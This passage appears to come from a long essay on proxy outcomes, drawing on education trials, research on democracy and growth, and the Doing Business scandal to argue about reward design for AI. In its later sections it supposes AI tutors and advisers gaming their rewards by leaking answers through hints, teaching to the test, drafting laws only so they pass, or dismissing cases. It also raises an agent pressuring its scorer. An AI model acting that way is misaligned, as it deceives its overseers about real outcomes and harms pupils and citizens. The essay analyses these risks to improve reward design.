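A surrogate index could combine scores and behaviour, but it would need different weights for each final outcome. An index fitted to college attendance would rate some teachers higher than one fitted to arrests would. Someone would have to decide how many extra college places are worth one fewer arrest, because data on proxies cannot settle that.

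### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

The academy is an unusually good place to compare early and later results. It assigns students to professors at random, so Rothstein's sorting problem doesn't arise. Everyone in a course sits the same exam, and one mathematics professor marks question 1 for all students, another marks question 2, and so on. Students must take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering, however badly they did in calculus.

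Carrell and West used records for 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007. They estimated each calculus professor's value-added once from marks in the calculus course and once from the same students' marks in later courses that build on it. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better raised marks by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Professors ranked differently on the two measures. The professor who ranked last for later courses ranked seventh best for calculus marks and sixth best in student evaluations. Across all professors, the estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15 between the two kinds of value-added.

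The negative correlation in this study is not statistically significant, although people often cite the study as proof that teachers who raise current marks harm later learning. Given how much the professors differed, the confidence interval includes every possible correlation, from −1 to 1. The professors' characteristics provide firmer evidence. Students of less experienced instructors without doctorates did better in calculus and worse afterwards. Students also gave higher ratings to professors who raised their current marks and lower ratings to those who helped them most in later courses.

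Professors at the academy see the exam in advance, so they can spend class time on what it covers. That may explain why current marks were such a poor guide to later results there, while kindergarten scores were a good one in Project STAR. Only children in the experiment took the STAR tests, which were not part of the state's regular testing programme, so teachers had less reason to prepare children for them.

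### Harm from pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme offers a year of schooling to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and chose among the applicants at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of these applicants to sixth grade.

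At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who attended were clearly ahead, especially in early literacy. Tennessee's programme ranked among the best in the country on gains of this kind. Most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten, and by third grade the children on the waiting list were ahead. In the table, a negative effect means a worse result for the children who were offered a place.

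| Outcome | Offered a place | Waiting list | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, third grade | 755.9 | 760.2 | −0.12 |
| Mathematics score, sixth grade | 317.1 | 323.6 | −0.18 |
| English score, sixth grade | 321.2 | 325.0 | −0.13 |
| Science score, sixth grade | 750.4 | 755.6 | −0.13 |
| Broke a school rule by sixth grade | 23.1% | 18.5% | −0.12 |
| Committed a major offence by sixth grade | 13.7% | 10.9% | −0.08 |
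| In special education, sixth grade | 11.7% | 8.4% | −0.11 |

Some families turned down a place, and some on the waiting list got one anyway. Allowing for this, Durkin and colleagues estimate that the effects of attending the programme were nearly twice as large, at −0.33 standard deviations for sixth-grade mathematics.

The test results are the most reliable part of the table. The differences in major offences and special education were no longer significant when the researchers filled in missing data with estimates. Schools also had an extra year to identify children in the programme as needing special education, so the gap in special education may not reflect harm. Among waiting-list children whose parents gave interviews, 63 per cent stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, and most of the rest attended the federal Head Start programme or private childcare.

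A learner rewarded for end-of-year results would have copied this programme. But sixth-grade scores are also proxies, and Project STAR shows how misleading later test scores can be. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Boston, which also used a lottery, children who got a preschool place scored no higher on elementary school tests but went further in education as adults. The Peabody Research Institute, which ran the Tennessee trial, has continued to follow the children in it through high school. The last of the older group will turn 26 in late 2031.

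### Why effects fade and return

Early gains often fade, as they did in Tennessee, although the harm found there is unusual. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) examined 87 randomised trials and found that most effects faded. It defines persistence as the later effect divided by the first one, so a gain that falls from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations has a persistence of 33 per cent. Persistence varied between programmes, but the features that researchers usually consider important explained little of the variation.

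Hart and colleagues looked at 29 programmes with results in both childhood and adulthood. The average adult effect was about 0.04 standard deviations. Programmes with larger early effects tended to have larger adult effects, but the relationship was not very strong. This pattern has several explanations, and the best choice of proxy depends on which one is right.

The simplest explanation is that other children catch up. Early literacy lessons often teach skills with a ceiling, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet. A child who learns them at four is ahead until everyone else learns them at five. If this is right, a developer should reward skills that keep growing, such as vocabulary and mathematical reasoning, and ignore gains that children would soon make anyway. But Durkin and colleagues report that researchers have had little success in finding classroom practices that improve such skills.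 Catching up can't explain why an effect would reappear in adulthood, or why the Tennessee children fell behind.

Another explanation is that good teaching builds habits that tests don't measure but employers value. In Project STAR, better kindergarten classes raised teachers' ratings of children's effort, initiative and behaviour in fourth grade. These ratings predicted earnings well and later test scores poorly, as they should if the explanation is right. But the improvement in ratings implied an earnings gain of only $139, compared with an actual gain of $483, and ratings existed for just 28 per cent of the children. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, by Hart, Bailey and colleagues, found that effects on social and emotional skills also fade. Records of behaviour are worth adding to a proxy, but gains in behaviour may not last much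 longer than gains in test scores.

Later schooling could also determine whether a gain lasts. "No one knows what went wrong in Tennessee," the early-education researcher Steven Barnett told Chalkbeat in *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. He suggested that the problem might be how elementary schools treated the children afterwards. Durkin and colleagues found no difference in the average quality of the two groups' later schools. But among the 12 per cent of children who went on to better schools with better teachers, those who had attended pre-kindergarten were ahead in third grade. This evidence is only suggestive, because children were not randomly assigned to those schools.

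If later schooling matters this much, the same early score can predict different later outcomes in different places and decades. Head Start may be an example. Durkin and colleagues describe a comparison of siblings born between 1976 and 1986 in which those who attended had better adult outcomes. When other researchers repeated the comparison with more recent children, the effects were mostly negative. An index fitted to the older families would have wrongly predicted a benefit for the newer ones.

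A more sceptical view is that many effects shrink and stay small, rather than disappearing and returning. They are then too small for most studies to detect in school but are sometimes visible in adulthood. The 29 programmes support this view, since their average adult effect was about as large as the faded childhood effect. Even so, a developer would not know how much to discount a given early gain, because the right discount differs between programmes in ways nobody can yet predict. In Project STAR, the adult effect was about ten times what fourth-grade scores implied.

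### Practice scores and exam scores with AI tutors

The same problem arises with AI tutors over much shorter periods. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other had teachers' notes on common mistakes and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Students practised with one of the tutors or with only their books and notes, then sat an exam without help in the same session.

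The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users did 17 per cent worse on the exam than students who had practised without AI. Many of the chatbot's users had asked it for the answers. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but its users did only about as well on the exam as the students without AI. Neither tool's practice gains led to better exam results.

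Other trials have found gains on unaided tests. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, as measured by tests at the end of each lesson. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. It reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English at the end of the programme.

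These two trials show how much a tutor's measured effect depends on when and how students are tested. Neither followed its students long enough to rule out fading like that in Project STAR, where three-quarters of the kindergarten gain had gone a year later. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4, so the trials don't show how well a current tutor would teach.

### What a rewarded tutor would learn to do

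None of these trials involved training a tutor on its pupils' results, but they suggest that a tutor rewarded for correct answers during practice would learn to give pupils the answers, since that is the quickest way to raise the score. It might do this by giving slightly more revealing hints whenever a pupil hesitated.

An unaided test at the end of each session would remove that incentive. The tutor would instead learn to teach whatever a pupil can pick up in an hour and remember for a few minutes, such as a formula or a standard method. The test would give it little reward for returning to last month's material or letting a pupil struggle with a hard problem.

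Rewarding the tutor for end-of-term exam results would encourage revision over several months, but also preparation for that particular exam. The tutor could become like the calculus professor who ranked seventh for students' marks in the current course and last for their marks in later courses. It would search far more thoroughly than a professor does for methods that raise current marks but not later ones. It would also get no credit for improving a pupil's effort or attendance unless this raised the exam mark.

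Developers have some advantages over schools here. They can randomly assign pupils to different versions of a tutor, which avoids the dispute over value-added, and a popular tutor would have enough pupils to average out most of the noise. They could test pupils on questions new to the tutor, and base part of the reward on results in the next course, with a different teacher and no AI. They would then have to wait a year or so for each round of training. Even then, they would not know whether the tutor raised adult earnings, because a child who starts using it at age six today will not turn 26 until 2046.

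## What if cases are few and goals disputed? Evidence from institutional reform

A tutoring company can test different versions of its product on thousands of pupils, but a government that rewrites its civil service law can try the change in only one country. It can look at a few dozen similar countries, but most of them are changing other things at the same time, and the effects may take decades to appear. Even then, people may disagree about whether the reform succeeded.

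Reliable advice would be very valuable. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, countries with better governance than usual for their income are 30 to 45 per cent less likely to see civil conflict break out in the next five to ten years.

### How long the fastest reformers took

The World Bank estimates that even the fastest countries took 15 to 30 years to get from the level of a fragile state such as Haiti to that of a functioning one such as Ghana. The table gives the time needed to reach a basic threshold on five measures.

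| Measure | Years at the pace of the 20 fastest countries | Years at the pace of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the military out of politics | 17 | 10 |
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption | 27 | 14 |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

Most countries improve far more slowly. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) rates government effectiveness from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore). Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, so it had gained at most 1.5 points in the 60 years since independence. At that pace, it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. For the 15 weakest states, the average time needed across three such measures was 672 years.

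Those totals are sensitive to the scores used. If Myanmar's true score were 2.0, the total would be 480 years. Few governments need to match Singapore, either. But Myanmar gained at most 0.025 points a year, far too little for anyone to tell from one year's score whether a reform had helped. In another set of ratings, the median country's scores for bureaucratic quality and corruption did not improve between 1985 and 2009.

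### Democracy and growth

Democratisation is one of the few large institutional changes with enough cases for statistical study. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) examined 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, which by their measure had 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They estimate that 25 years after a lasting transition, GDP per person is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

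The economic gain from democracy comes slowly. In MIT News' *Study*, Acemoglu explains that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15. Dictatorships often collapse during economic crises, so a new democracy tends to start in a recession. Someone who judged the change by its first five years could easily conclude it had failed.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by including GDP from the previous four years in their main equation:

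y = βD + γ₁y₋₁ + γ₂y₋₂ + γ₃y₋₃ + γ₄y₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

In this equation, y is the logarithm of a country's GDP per person, y₋₁ is its value a year earlier, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect covers permanent differences between countries, and the year effect covers events that affect all of them equally. The long-run effect of democracy is β / (1 − γ), where γ is the sum of the four γ terms. The estimates are 0.787 per cent for β and 0.963 for γ. Roughly, democracy adds 0.8 per cent to GDP per person each year, and the country keeps 96.3 per cent of its accumulated gain from one year to the next. The total gain approaches 0.787 / 0.037, or about 21 per cent.

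Like temporal-difference learning, this calculation builds a distant result from one-year changes, so it is very sensitive to γ. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, object that the equation gives every country the same underlying growth rate. If countries follow different paths, the method treats lasting differences between them as gains and losses that fade slowly, which makes the estimate of γ too high.

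When Pesaran and Smith let the paths differ, the first-year effect rose slightly, to 0.947 per cent, but countries kept only 83.6 per cent of their gains each year. The long-run effect therefore fell to 0.947 / 0.164, or about 6 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure in a footnote, from a version with a separate trend for each country. Markus Eberhardt let the effect of democracy itself vary between countries in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* (2019) and got an intermediate result.

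| Analysis | Long-run effect on GDP per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, main method | 21.2% | 7.2 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, separate country trends | 6.1% | Not given |
| Eberhardt, effect varies by country | About 12% | Not given |
| Pesaran and Smith, 148 countries | 5.8% | 3.6 |
| Pesaran and Smith, only the 73 countries whose status changed | 4.3% | 3.0 |

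All five estimates are positive. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 35 per cent for the first and from −1 to 13 per cent for the fourth, so both are compatible with a moderate benefit.

Acemoglu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on γ in this way. They compared countries that democratised with dictatorships whose recent GDP had been similar, without assuming a formula for how GDP changed afterwards, and found a gain of 20 to 25 per cent. A third method used regional waves of democratisation, on the reasoning that a wave among a country's neighbours makes its own transition more likely for reasons unrelated to its economy. This gave about 25 per cent, but Eberhardt found that the long-run result was not statistically significant without Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which account for less than 1 per cent of the data. By contrast, Chen, Chernozhukov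 and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, removed two known statistical biases from the original estimates and got substantially larger effects.

The effect of democracy on growth may also have changed. Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, estimate that between 2001 and 2019, a country one standard deviation more democratic grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. They think democracy reduced investment, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues think it increased it. To separate cause from correlation, Narita and Sudo used historical facts that predict democracy today, such as death rates among European colonists. This method works only if those facts affect modern growth through democracy alone, and Narita and Sudo accept that none is ideal. If their estimate is right anyway, a model trained on twentieth-century outcomes would give bad advice in the twenty-first.

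More data will not settle this soon. Halving a standard error takes about four times as much data, and these studies already include most of the world's countries. Many of the 122 transitions also came in regional waves, so they are not independent outcomes. Even a precise answer would leave a credit-assignment problem, because free elections, limits on the executive and wider political participation tend to occur together. Acemoglu and colleagues measure their combined effect, but a government usually wants to know which to adopt first.

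### Form without function

Growth and lower corruption take so long that funders judge reforms by what they can see sooner: laws passed, agencies created, scores on governance indices and the rating a project gets when its funding ends. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* describes donors' preference for counting money spent, reforms undertaken and procedures followed.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that these measures reward "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the appearance of successful organisations elsewhere without doing what they do. In the Solomon Islands, foreign aid paid for a modern, multimillion-dollar courthouse and jail. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited. The World Bank gives a similar example from Iraq, where the occupation authority set up commissions on subjects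 ranging from tourism to the environment alongside struggling ministries.

Mozambique's public finances are a less extreme case. The country passed new laws and installed an advanced information system, and an international assessment ranked its financial management above every African country's except South Africa's and Mauritius's. Money moved more efficiently, but Mozambique averaged a B for changes on paper and a C for putting them into practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

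A 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for buildings, training and more teachers. Enrolment rose, and many people considered the programme a major success. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent, and national tests found no systematic improvement in basic reading and arithmetic. The programme would have received an excellent rating if judged on budgets, buildings and enrolment.

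Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases because they knew them well, so the cases can't show how common mimicry is. The unchanged absence rate doesn't prove that India's programme did nothing, because enrolment was growing and nobody knows what would have happened without the programme. Pritchett and colleagues recommend copying for problems with a technical solution that works everywhere, such as vaccines, but they think it fails where thousands of employees must use their judgement every day, as in schools and courts.

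Their other concern is "premature load bearing", in which outsiders give a new organisation tasks that are too complex, too soon, and it fails. The failure discredits an organisation that might have become capable if it had started with simpler work.

### The *Doing Business* index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index was a proxy that its designers wanted governments to aim at. It scored regulation in nine areas, including starting a business, getting construction permits, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. The Bank's *Economies Improving Business Regulation and Empowering Entrepreneurs* (2010) explains that the index ranked countries, named the year's top reformers and was meant to motivate reform.

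Governments responded to the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings. Rwanda had a dedicated Doing Business Unit and came first and second in the Bank's reports on regulatory reform over two years, according to *Business reform superstar* (Villarino, 2011). Aiming at the index was legitimate, and a shorter wait for a permit is useful in itself, but some points were easier to gain than others. *Doing Business 2011* notes that governments could cut the days needed to open a business fairly easily, while expanding a credit bureau's coverage of the population was harder and slower. *Amidst Controversy, World Bank to Review Influential Rankings* (Global Issues, 2012) points out that the index also omitted corruption, skills and infrastructure. A country could therefore climb the rankings without addressing its businesses' biggest obstacles.

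The ranking eventually became valuable enough for people to change the data. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the World Bank paused the next one. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, found problems with the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report*. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators found the office of the bank's president, Jim Kim, had pressed staff to change the method in ways that would raise China's score. The bank was campaigning for more capital at the time. The investigators also criticised Kristalina Georgieva, a senior official at the bank who later led the International Monetary Fund. She rejected their findings about her role. The bank ended the index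 in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

Drug companies choose which proxy to improve, but they usually can't persuade the laboratory to change a patient's blood test results. Here, the organisation that produced the measure depended on the governments it measured. This case is a human precedent for Byrnes's worry that a capable agent might pressure whoever scores it.

### Disagreement about success

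An honest index would not have satisfied everyone. In *A Landmark Victory* (2021), the Oakland Institute, a campaign group, celebrated the end of *Doing Business* because it believes the index encouraged the seizure of land and natural resources in poorer countries. A reform that made land easier to buy could count as a success on the index even though it was a failure for farmers who lost their land. Wei's first condition for easy verification, that everyone agrees on what a good answer is, is not met here even if the measurements are perfect.

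Even reducing corruption can be a disputed goal. Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, argues that in countries in conflict, what outsiders call bad governance is often a rational choice. A president who gives rival commanders control of ministries may be doing so to keep the peace. If a reformer replaced the commanders' allies with officials who had passed an exam, the corruption score would improve, but the commanders might go back to war.

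Part of that dispute is about forecasts. The World Bank estimates that an average civil war costs a medium-sized developing country more than 30 years of economic growth. A reform that raised the risk of war by 10 percentage points would cost about three years of growth on average, and someone who learned this might drop the reform without changing their goals. Evidence can narrow disagreements of this kind, but it can't settle how much growth a government should give up for free elections, or whose land it should protect.

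### Small problems and quick checks

In *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, also from 2012, Pritchett and colleagues propose a different approach. Reformers start with a problem that local people have identified, not with a solution from abroad. They try a small change, check the result quickly, and then keep, revise or drop the change. Managers protect staff who depart from the usual procedure. Many people take part, so that the reform still has support after outsiders leave.

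In the Solomon Islands, a team might begin with the 800 waiting cases instead of a building. It could pay for a magistrate to visit one district every fortnight, then count how many cases had been settled after six weeks. If few were settled because witnesses couldn't afford to travel, the team could try holding hearings in villages next. Checking every six weeks would give the team about 87 chances to learn in ten years.

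The cases from Mozambique and the Solomon Islands support the diagnosis behind this method, since both reforms began with a foreign model instead of a local complaint. But they are not evidence that the method works. Testing that would require comparing places that used the method with similar places that didn't, preferably with a lottery deciding which places used it, and checking them again after the outside help had ended.

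The main doubt is whether small successes add up. Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that few local projects have changed a whole system. They cite Grameen Bank, which lends to poor people in Bangladesh and has achieved a great deal for its members without fundamentally altering the country's financial system. Local gains can also depend on something scarce. If a district cleared its backlog because it had the best magistrate in the country, a second district couldn't do the same.

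The World Bank is more hopeful, describing reform as a spiral in which early results build confidence and confidence makes deeper changes possible. It draws on countries such as Chile, Indonesia and Timor-Leste, which had considerable success in preventing or recovering from violence. But countries picked for their success can't show how often the same approach failed elsewhere. Even if the spiral works and each turn is quick, the whole process may still take a generation.

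### A reward for an AI adviser

An AI adviser rewarded for getting laws passed would learn to write laws that pass, whether or not they work. It would also make mimicry easier, because a model can draft a procurement code, a training manual and an anti-corruption strategy in an afternoon. Before such models, these documents at least showed that a ministry could organise the work of writing them. Even sound advice could overload a ministry, for example if the adviser made forty recommendations and the ministry had the staff to carry out only three.

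A better reward would measure a service where people use it. For schools, it could combine unannounced visits to check whether teachers are present with tests of what pupils have learned. Some results would be available within a term. A large country could try the adviser's suggestions in a hundred districts chosen by lottery and compare them with a hundred others. This would provide both the missing cases and a control group. The people collecting the data would need to be independent of the adviser and the government, as the history of *Doing Business* shows.

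Any single measure could still be abused. An adviser rewarded for reducing a court's backlog could recommend dismissing all 800 cases. Asking the people involved whether they got a fair hearing would reveal this, and a repeat visit two years later would show whether the improvement had lasted. Part of the reward would be delayed by two years rather than twenty-five.

This approach doesn't extend to decisions that a country makes only once, such as whether to hold elections before militias disarm. A country can't use a lottery to give half its districts a different constitution. An adviser could make dated forecasts of what would happen under each option and let the government decide which result it wanted. Others could later score only the forecasts for the option the government chose.
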